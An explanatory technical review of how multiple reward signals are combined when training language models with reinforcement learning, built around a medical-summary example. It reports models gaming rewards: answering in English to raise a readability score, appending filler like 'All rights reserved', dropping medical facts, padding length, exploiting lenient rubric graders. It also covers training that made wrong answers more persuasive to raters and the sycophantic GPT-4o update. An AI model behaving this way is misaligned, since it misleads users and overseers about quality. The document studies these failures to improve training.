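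They compared GRPO with MO-GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Afterwards GPT-4o-mini compared each model's translations with those of the untrained model, taking into account both accuracy and readability for children and non-native speakers. No model had trained on this comparison, so the win rate is the best measure of quality in the experiment. These are the results for Llama:

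| Training | BLEURT, Japanese | Readability, Japanese | Win rate, Japanese | BLEURT, Chinese | Difficulty, Chinese (lower is easier) | Win rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 0.69 | −2.44 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 0.62 | −2.98 | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 0.60 | −3.15 | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 0.71 | −2.55 | 71.7% |

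GRPO and Dr. GRPO greatly improved readability but made the translations worse than before training. MO-GRPO improved readability only slightly, but the judge clearly preferred its translations. Skipping the division in Dr. GRPO did not help, as the influence formula predicts.

One example shows how the readability score rose. The source sentence described technology changing people's lives over the past decade, with many now working from home. A tenth of the way through GRPO training, the model still translated it into Japanese. By a third of the way, it was answering with a simple English sentence about technology changing our lives and no longer mentioned working from home. This answer scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no Japanese, and therefore no difficult Japanese words.

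BLEURT did little to prevent this. The untranslated English answer scored 0.57, only 0.12 less than the MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation, which scored 0.69. But the English answer's readability score was 0.59 higher than the translation's 0.40. With fixed weights that add up to 1, the translation would have had the higher total only if the weight on readability had been below about 0.17.

The other two models exploited the same weakness less drastically. Qwen left the title of a painting in English. Sarashina, a Japanese model, translated a headline and then added a long English explanation of the translation. The judge still preferred Sarashina's translations to those of the untrained model in 66% of cases after GRPO training, and in 77% after MO-GRPO training. With MO-GRPO, Sarashina also scored 0.69 on BLEURT, close to the 0.70 it reached when trained on BLEURT alone.

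### Was the spread or the score at fault?

Two things were wrong in these runs. The readability scores varied more than BLEURT, which gave them more influence, and they also rewarded text in the wrong language. Ichihara and colleagues separated the two by repairing the Chinese score. Whenever an automatic detector didn't recognise an output as Chinese, the output received a difficulty of 10, a very large penalty on this scale. They then trained Llama again:

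| Training | Win rate, original score | Not in Chinese, original score | Win rate, repaired score | Not in Chinese, repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 1.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 28.3% | 70.7% | 69.6% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 71.7% | 5.6% | 74.0% | 0.6% |

Either remedy alone prevented the collapse. GRPO with the repaired score did about as well as MO-GRPO with the original one, and the gap between the two methods shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5.

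Even with the penalty, the readability score varied more than BLEURT, so GRPO still trained mainly on readability, which now pushed the model towards writing Chinese. Unequal influence therefore did serious damage here because the dominant score rewarded the wrong thing. Under MO-GRPO, the readability score still treated English as easy to read, but the method worked because writing English now lost more on BLEURT than it gained on readability.

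This helps the summariser only if its developer knows what to repair. Software can easily check whether a text is in Chinese, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a summary has lost the condition that made a finding true. The experiment is also limited evidence about readers, because the win rates came from a single language model's judgements.

### Health answers that lose information

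Losing content is a more realistic danger for a summariser than switching language, and it happened to some of the models trained to answer patients' questions. In *RephQA*, the first version of the RepQA paper, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report results on 533 public-health questions. They aimed for answers with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6 and no medical jargon, and measured accuracy by a second model's results on the multiple-choice test.

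They also tried a version of GRPO that addresses the problem of every token getting the same advantage. It shifts more of the jargon reward onto tokens that belong to medical terms, so that those words bear most of the penalty. The figures below are simple averages over the four types of question in the test:

| Model | Grade, untrained | Grade, GRPO | Grade, jargon-weighted | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, jargon-weighted |
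|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 77.9% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 85.9% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| BioMistral 7B | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 74.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% |

Accuracy mostly fell, although the paper describes it as maintained. Under GRPO, it fell in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question type, rose in two and stayed the same in two. With the jargon-weighted version, it fell in 11. That version cut the share of medical terms from between 4% and 5% before training to between 1% and 2%, and some of the removed terms probably carried information needed to answer the questions. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but Qwen's drop of nearly five points under GRPO is less likely to be.

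Reinforcement learning may not have caused all of this. Prompting the untrained Qwen model for simpler answers lowered its grade to 4.5 and its accuracy to 76.0%, a larger loss than under training. Llama did better when prompted than when trained, with a grade of 6.1 and an accuracy of 79.2%. Developers should therefore compare any trained summariser with the same model given a good prompt.

It is also unclear whether accuracy was part of the reward. The first version of the paper lists it among the reward signals, but the reward formula in the revised version leaves it out. Either accuracy was included and the readability components outweighed it for Qwen, or nothing in the reward penalized the model for dropping facts.

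### Rewarding short sentences and common words

*Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the work closest to the summariser example. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public, using proximal policy optimisation instead of GRPO. At first, the only reward was the Automated Readability Index, a traditional formula that combines word length in characters with sentence length. Training was unstable, and the outputs sometimes shrank to a single sentence. Because the reward had only one component, unequal influence between components can't explain this failure, so the fault lay in the score.

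They then rewarded words and sentences separately:

reward = 4.0 × average log word frequency − b × average sentence length

Word frequencies came from English Wikipedia. On this scale "big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so the model gained by choosing the commoner word. The researchers reported four values of b, from 0.05 to 0.2. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest, with the grade from the Automated Readability Index:

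| Reward | Grade | Words per sentence | Average log word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 15.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| Automated Readability Index | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Two components, b = 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 12.7 |
| Two components, b = 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

The formula-trained model and the model with b = 0.2 reached almost the same final grade in different ways, which the grade alone does not show. Training on the formula shortened the sentences and left the vocabulary nearly as uncommon as before. With the two-component reward, the model replaced more of the rare words, which is arguably what a lay reader needs most.

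Splitting the score did not remove the incentive to cheat. As training went on, more and more outputs ended in stray phrases such as "All rights reserved." Suppose an abstract has six sentences of 21 words each. Adding that three-word sentence lowers the average length to 18.4 words and the sentence-length part of the Flesch-Kincaid formula by a full grade, without explaining anything. With b = 0.5, the addition would earn about 1.3 points. To earn as much from vocabulary, the model would have to make its words about 38% more common on average. With b = 0.05, a rise of about 3% would match the reward for the added sentence. This fits the observed results, since at b = 0.5 the model was adding filler within the first few hundred steps, and training soon collapsed.

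Wang and colleagues also tried to penalise the filler with a third reward, based on how much word frequency varied between sentences, but had little success. In the end, they chose the version of each model saved just before its output deteriorated. Their results therefore depend on someone watching for the decline, and would probably be worse after a fixed number of steps.

Three authors checked 5% of the test outputs, about ten abstracts per model, and found no invented facts. In one case, though, the original abstract said that zinc ions inhibit the outward movement of part of a protein channel, and the simplified version said that they stop the channel's parts from moving. Without a specialist, the three couldn't decide whether dropping "outward" made the statement wrong. Readers without scientific training would be even less likely to notice a change like this.

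### Protecting the content

Two papers from 2026 use rewards that discourage the model from deleting content. *RLDE* (2026), a method for editing documents step by step, identifies deleting text to raise readability as a form of reward hacking. Its reward uses fixed weights of 0.40 for readability, 0.35 for fluency and 0.25 for grammar, then subtracts penalties for changes in meaning and length. *Right at My Level* (2026) uses GRPO to simplify texts for language learners. One component of its reward is the share of content words at or below the learner's level. A model could raise this share by deleting sentences that contain hard words, but separate rewards for preserving meaning and for coherence discourage this.

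Other scores can have the opposite problem and encourage longer text. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) rewards a model for matching a reference simplification, since no suitable readability score exists for Catalan. Longer outputs were more likely to include words from the reference, so the reward needed a length penalty.

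The checks on meaning are also automatic scores, with errors that a model can learn to exploit. Only tests on readers could show whether these checks protect understanding. A search for 2026 studies that tested readers' comprehension after training on a readability reward found none. The nearest evidence is still the comparison by Guo and colleagues, in which the formulas gave the model's summaries better scores but readers understood the human ones better. That study compared finished summaries, so it didn't measure how much comprehension changes as a model trains on a readability score.

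## Scores that imitate human raters as a reward

The preference score, the other half of the summariser's reward, can respond to qualities that no readability formula measures, such as tone or whether an explanation is coherent. It also reproduces the raters' weaknesses and has others of its own.

### From comparisons to a score

Most preference scores start from pairs. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

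P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A 1.2 and summary B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that raters would choose A 69% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so it is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Lowering this loss over thousands of pairs raises the scores of responses that resemble the ones raters chose. Baldo and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples for their counselling reward model, which then scored the preferred response higher in 78% of test pairs.

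The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero and no fixed range. A developer who wants scores between 0 and 1 has to compress them. The usual logistic curve maps 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.77 and 0.60, a gap of 0.17. If training later raises both scores by 3, the formula still predicts a 69% preference for A, but the compressed gap shrinks to 0.018. Under sum-then-normalise with fixed weights, the preference score would then lose most of its influence just because the summaries had improved.

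In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, PrefBERT, on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 for quality. They rescaled each rating s to (s − 1)/4, so that the ratings ran from 0 to 1. PrefBERT reads a reference answer along with the new one and predicts the rescaled rating.

The third method needs no training. A general language model grades each response against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For the blood-pressure trial, a rubric might give 4 points for saying that the drug lowered blood pressure, 3 for mentioning patients with kidney disease and 3 for saying that only the higher dose worked. The response "The drug lowers blood pressure" would score 0.4. A rubric reward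 is itself a sum with fixed weights, so a response can make up for missing one criterion by meeting another.

### Approval, truth and usefulness

A score learned from human raters predicts which response a person would choose after reading them under the conditions in which the raters worked. If the raters had no time to check the facts, the score can't reliably separate a true statement from a plausible false one. It also doesn't measure whether a response turned out to be useful a week later, because the raters made their choices before then.

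*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how much approval the training reward predicts. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The summariser's preference score is the third kind. It can be wrong because it mispredicts the raters' judgments or because it accurately predicts mistaken ones. More rating data helps with mispredictions but not with mistakes that most raters share.

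### Length, style and agreement

Some of the bias comes from how people vote. *compar:IA*, a public website run by the French government, collects votes on pairs of chatbot answers in French. Its 2026 report, *compar:IA*, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. It also cites evidence that the opening of an answer disproportionately affects the verdict. Many of these effects are ordinary habits of judgment rather than slips, so they are hard to remove while collecting the votes.

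Reward models can exaggerate these habits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make each one longer, more list-like, heavier on jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing little else. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs. The models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time, close to what people wanted. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs. Across all five features, the correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

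The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of the pairs behind these reward models, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This may be because experts both use technical terms and give good answers. A reward model that learns to treat technical terms as a sign of quality will reward them even where they add nothing. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse, disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

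Length shows what optimisation does with such a bias. Li, Chang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions, once with PrefBERT as the only reward and once with a larger reward model that had learned from 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and so did four of the researchers, who didn't know which model had written what:

| Training reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
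|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Larger reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

With the larger reward model, answers reached the maximum permitted length by step 60. GPT-4 rated them as highly as the answers produced after training with PrefBERT, but human raters put them well below the untrained model's. A developer who tested the result with a language-model judge would have missed the problem, because the judge also favoured long answers. PrefBERT may have avoided this because it compares each answer with a reference of ordinary length. The developer of the summariser could make the same comparison wherever a good human-written summary exists.

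The evidence on *sycophancy*, or agreement with the user, is less clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people and reward models chose it in about 50%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after training on preferences, but that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their combination is responsible. A summariser has no user's opinion to echo, so the nearest equivalent is probably telling patients what they hope to hear about a treatment.

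### Raters persuaded by wrong answers

Wen and colleagues asked whether training could also make wrong answers more convincing, which is harder to notice than longer answers. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters, who could also see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different rewards, one learned from judgments of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences.

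| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the raters' simple tests.

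This has not held up as an example of a natural failure of ordinary training, although many later papers cited it as one. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model had received only the first few hundred tokens of passages averaging about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the truncated text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not received the passage at all. Neither kind of model could favor the truth, so training could improve little besides persuasion.

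Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment with the full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. They did not repeat the tests on human raters or the experiment with the task-specific reward, and they looked only briefly at the programming task.

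*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that training libraries commonly cut text, and that withholding the passage imitates real raters, who can't check a long document in the time they have. The original result is therefore poor evidence about well-built training, but a fair warning about one particular design. A preference model that scores a summary without receiving the research paper has the same limitation as those reward models. It can reward a confident tone and a clear structure, but it can't detect that the dose is missing.

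### Training against a rubric

Rubrics seem to answer this objection, since a criterion can specifically require the dose. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published a study that tested how well rubrics work when a policy is trained on the grades. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The training grader was either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three stronger models mentioned earlier, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the answers to 300 test questions in each subject but had no part in the training.

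Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% for the stronger grader. It wrongly gave credit on 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. During training, the errors became much more concentrated in what the policy had just learned to do. The share of newly earned science credit from GPT-4o-mini that the whole panel rejected rose from 63% to 75%, similar to the rise on medical questions described earlier. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 19% and 28%. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a policy trained to maximise its scores.

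In 36% of the cases where graders wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated. This could easily happen with the choppy summary of the blood-pressure trial, where a lenient grader could read "Some took a higher dose," fill in the missing connection, and award all 10 points. The remaining cases were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

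Using a better grader did not fix the gaps in the rubric itself. The split described earlier between judges with and without the rubric was wide even for the policy trained with the stronger grader. On medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred that policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the criteria, since about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something unwanted. After training, the policy met more of the first kind of criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

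Rubric writers can easily list what a summary should include, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. This evidence is correlational because nobody tested whether reweighting the criteria would remove the decline. Each configuration also ran only once, and all the judges were language models.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers given the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward under the weak grader kept rising to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to learn what the rubric omits.

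### Penalties written during training

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues instead kept a preference model as the main reward, arguing that it can capture qualities nobody manages to write down. They used written criteria only to penalize habits they wanted to discourage. These penalties slowed the decline in quality seen when training on the preference model alone.

GLM 5.2, a large language model, proposed the penalties. It read 32 responses at a time, each labelled by whether its advantage was positive or negative, and looked for suspicious habits in those that training was reinforcing. It could propose a penalty only if the habit appeared in at least two groups. A smaller model then checked every response against the current list. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, for habits such as stacking several questions into one. After training on the reward model alone, over 90% of responses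 showed at least one of these habits, and the average response showed more than four. With the penalties, the average was below two.

None of these habits is bad in a single reply. A counsellor may well start with "Okay". But the reward model scored replies one at a time, so it could not detect that most of them now started the same way. Baldo and colleagues tried multi-turn conversations, which gave the reward model the earlier replies as context, but the benchmark score still fell while the reward rose.

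They also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which a response without the habits beat one with them, and trained a new reward model on these and the original data. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, against 78.5% before. A policy trained on it again improved and then got worse, this time mostly through different habits. This is probably the study's most useful result for someone choosing a preference model, because it shows that accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how a score behaves under optimisation, and that a reward model can still have other faults after the known ones are fixed.

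GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the main counselling benchmark, which could have biased the scores in the method's favour. A second judge, Kimi K3, gave the same ranking, and its final scores were 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without. No people rated the outputs. Penalties work only on habits that are visible in a sample of responses. An evaluator that reads summaries without the original papers could spot that the summaries all open the same way, but not that they all leave out the same kind of condition.

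### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a reward based on approval was a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and it made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

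According to that account, the company trains its models with several reward signals, and the choice of signals and their relative weights both shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift.

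OpenAI didn't publish the weights, the number of signals, how it combined them, or what the primary signal measured. It also didn't report any run without the thumbs signal, so it's unknown how much of the change came from that signal. Readers therefore can't conclude from the account that any particular weight was too high.

OpenAI's account nonetheless matches what the influence formula predicts for a weighted sum. A new component reduces the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. The primary reward has an influence of 1 when it is the only component, and this falls to 0.71 when an uncorrelated signal with the same weighted standard deviation is added. If the two signals instead have a correlation of −0.5, because users reward flattery that the primary signal penalises, the influence falls to 0.50. These figures are only illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't said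 that it uses a weighted sum or GRPO.

OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward. A trial with a small group of users went well, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were good. None of its checks before deployment tested for sycophancy. The developer of the summariser would make the same mistake by training on predicted ratings and then judging the result by asking readers how much they liked it.

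### How far preference overlaps with readability

As explained earlier, the sum counts readability twice if raters prefer easy texts. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how strong this preference is. It describes several systems entered in the 2026 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems. Each system researches a topic and writes a report with citations. Human assessors compared reports from two of these systems, along with other teams' entries, on 17 topics. They preferred the system built on the open model GLM-5 on 13 of the 17, even though its reports covered fewer of the required points.

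The favored system's text was also easier to read on all 17 topics. Its average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 15.7, against 22.2 for the other system, and its sentences averaged 22 words instead of 35. Zendel and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of the readability difference and the strength of the preference (rank correlation 0.27, p = 0.30). Such a correlation would be expected if readability had driven the preference.

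Seventeen topics are too few to settle the matter. A correlation of 0.27 in a sample of that size is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.65, so the effect could still be moderate. The two systems also differed in structure, tone and length, and because the same one was always easier to read, the data can't separate the effect of readability from the effects of those other differences. On 25 different topics assessed later, the assessors leaned towards the other system, though not significantly. Those assessors had first listed facts from the source documents. Perhaps checking facts makes people care less about readability, but the change of topics could also explain the result.

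How much any overlap matters depends on the order of normalisation. Suppose, for illustration, that the two scores also have a correlation of 0.27 within the summariser's groups, and that their standard deviations are again 0.20 for readability and 0.05 for preference. Each additional point of readability then goes with about 0.07 additional points of preference (0.27 × 0.05 / 0.20). With weights of one half, this raises readability's effective weight only from 0.50 to about 0.53. Readability dominates this sum because of its larger spread, not because of double counting.

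Under normalise-then-sum, both scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the overlap is the full 0.27. Readability's effective weight becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64, while the part of preference unrelated to readability contributes 0.48. Weights of 0.41 for readability and 0.59 for preference would make these contributions equal, though that may not be the right goal. If raters already value ease of reading about as much as the developer does, the readability component isn't needed. It is useful only if the developer wants easier texts than the raters ask for, for example because the raters read better than the patients will.

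A reward model can also differ from the raters in how it scores jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples include the sentence "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", which has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 7.6, and a jargon version beginning "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which has a grade of about 30. A reward model biased towards jargon would tend to score the jargon version higher, and the readability score would usefully correct for that. But the reward models also often chose vague answers where people didn't, and a readability formula doesn't penalise missing details either. Across a group, these two effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero between the scores, even though both reward the summary that leaves out the dose.

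## Rules that stop one component from paying for another

In a weighted sum, a gain on one component can offset a loss on another, which is called *compensation*. Unequal weights change how large the gain must be, but they don't prevent compensation. With weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on readability, a summary that loses 0.1 in accuracy can keep the same total reward by gaining 0.9 in readability.

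In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a user writes "My baby has a fever." A model trained on a sum of separately scored criteria replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One was that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Through training on the sum, the model had learned to collect points for extra material, whether or not it got the main decision right.

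### Paying one component only when another is satisfied

Gating changes what a component is worth. If r₁ is the component that matters most and t is a threshold, then

gated r₂ = r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, otherwise 0

Liu and colleagues applied this to their length reward, which they paid only when the answer was also correct. On a hard problem with no correct answer in the group, every reward is then zero and short wrong answers gain nothing. The gate also matters when some answers are right. Here is a group of eight, with weights of 0.5:

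| Answer | Number | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | +1.98 | 1 | +2.33 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.5 | +0.54 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| Wrong and short | 2 | 0.5 | +0.54 | 0 | −0.54 |
| Wrong and long | 4 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.54 |

In the influence formula, the gate changes the sign of the covariance. For yes-or-no components, the covariance between correctness and gated length is the share of answers that satisfy both, multiplied by the share of all answers that are wrong. This product can't be negative, so the length component can no longer make the influence of correctness negative.

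Liu and colleagues tried the gate on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with both orders of normalisation:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over limit | Average accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

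Adding the gate to GDPO raised the AIME score from below the untrained model's to above it. Adding it to GRPO recovered part of the drop on AIME but did not change the five-test average. Most of the improvement comes from AIME's 30 problems, so its size is uncertain.

But the gate led to more overlong answers, probably because the model no longer earns a reward for keeping a wrong answer short. On the easier MATH test, where the gated GDPO model gets 94% right, only 1.4% of its answers were too long. The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, which it had not done without the gate.

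### Choosing the component that controls the gate

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published the trust-anchored gating mentioned earlier. It multiplies the reward by one component, the *anchor* r₁, and gives each of the others a weight λ:

R = r₁ × (1 + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ) / (1 + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only other component and λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. These are the gated totals in the table of eight answers, so under sum-then-normalise the method gives the same updates as Liu and colleagues' gate. The method adds a proof and a procedure for picking the anchor.

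In the small model, where a policy pursues either the primary or the auxiliary reward, a response that earns only the auxiliary reward gets 0, the lowest possible total, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove that training then drives the probability of pursuing the primary reward to 1 from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as some attempts succeed. The proof makes the same simplifying assumptions as their proof of the collapse and also assumes that the anchor is the primary reward.

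To find the anchor, they train a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps. They then let each copy write text and compute its drift:

drift = average over tokens of log(probability under the copy / probability under the original model)

The component with the smallest drift becomes the anchor, and joint training restarts from the original model. The idea is that a shortcut, such as a nine-token guess, is very rare in the original model's output, so a copy that has learned one writes text the original would hardly ever produce. Drift therefore has to be measured on the copy's text. For the 4B Qwen3 model, it was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The equivalent measure on the original model's text gave 0.15 and 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor. Measured on the copies' text, correctness had the smaller drift in all eight comparisons, by factors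 of 2.8 to 23.

But drift measures how far a component moves the model, not how much the component matters. If every response got the same score on some component, all the advantages would be zero, the copy would not move, and the method would select this useless component. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants. Their method also assumes that at least one component has no shortcut.

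With the anchor elected this way, the results on mathematics with the brevity reward were:

| Model and reward | pass@4 | Tokens per answer | Correct and under 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, trust-anchored | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% |
| 4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| 4B, trust-anchored | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The gate kept most of the benefit of correctness-only training, which equal weights had largely lost, and still shortened answers by about a third or more. With the flawed check that rewarded negative answers, the gate matched correctness-only training at both sizes. On programming tasks, pass@4 was at least as high as with correctness alone, and the programs ran 11–14% faster.

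Rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy. The 4B model's accuracy on single attempts fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. Two Llama models lost more, ending at 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% when only correctness was rewarded. About 70% of the 1.7B model's short answers were wrong. The gate doesn't reward short wrong answers, but a model that learns to be brief on problems it can solve seems to be brief on the others too. Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 changed the 1.7B model's accuracy by less than three points.

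### A penalty that adjusts to the group

A gate set to zero treats all failing responses alike, however good they are otherwise. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLMR*, keep those differences. They train models on creative writing, with a reward model for quality and a checker for explicit rules such as word limits. From each text that breaks a rule, they subtract

δ = (n × v + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

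where n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a rule, v is the highest score among those, and γ is a margin. This puts the best rule-breaking text exactly γ below the new group average.

In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3 for quality, and the second breaks a rule. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, and GRPO gives advantages of +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. The rule-breaking text can't get a positive advantage, no matter how well it is written. But the update discourages the third text even more, although that text follows the rules. The formula has no solution when every text breaks a rule, so the method drops such groups.

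On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training on an equal-weight average of the rewards gave a writing score of 7.13 and 84.0% accuracy on a test of following checkable instructions. RLMR reached 7.93 and 86.7%. RLMR also filters out uninformative groups. Without that filter it scored 7.34 and 87.1%, so most of the gain in writing came from the filter. In a human comparison on 200 prompts, RLMR won 33.5% against the equal-weight average, and the rest were ties or losses. The abstract's figure of 72.75% doesn't match this or the other comparison in the paper.

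### When everything must hold at once

Taking the lowest score removes compensation completely:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

If the reward is the minimum of the two scores, a summary with a readability of 0.9 and a preference score of 0.3 gets 0.3, and making it more readable doesn't raise the reward. The scores need comparable scales, though, because if preference scores are usually lower than readability scores, the minimum is usually the preference score.

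The minimum also failed in Li and colleagues' tests. With the brevity reward, both Qwen3 models ended up writing nine-token answers, with a pass@4 of 0.142 and 0.219. Under this rule, a correct 300-token solution gets no reward, the same as a wrong guess. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers were both correct and short. A bare guess always meets the length limit, and the trained models' guesses were right 12.5% and 20.5% of the time, so lucky guesses were probably the easiest way to get any reward. Trust-anchored gating avoids this by giving half the reward for a correct long answer.

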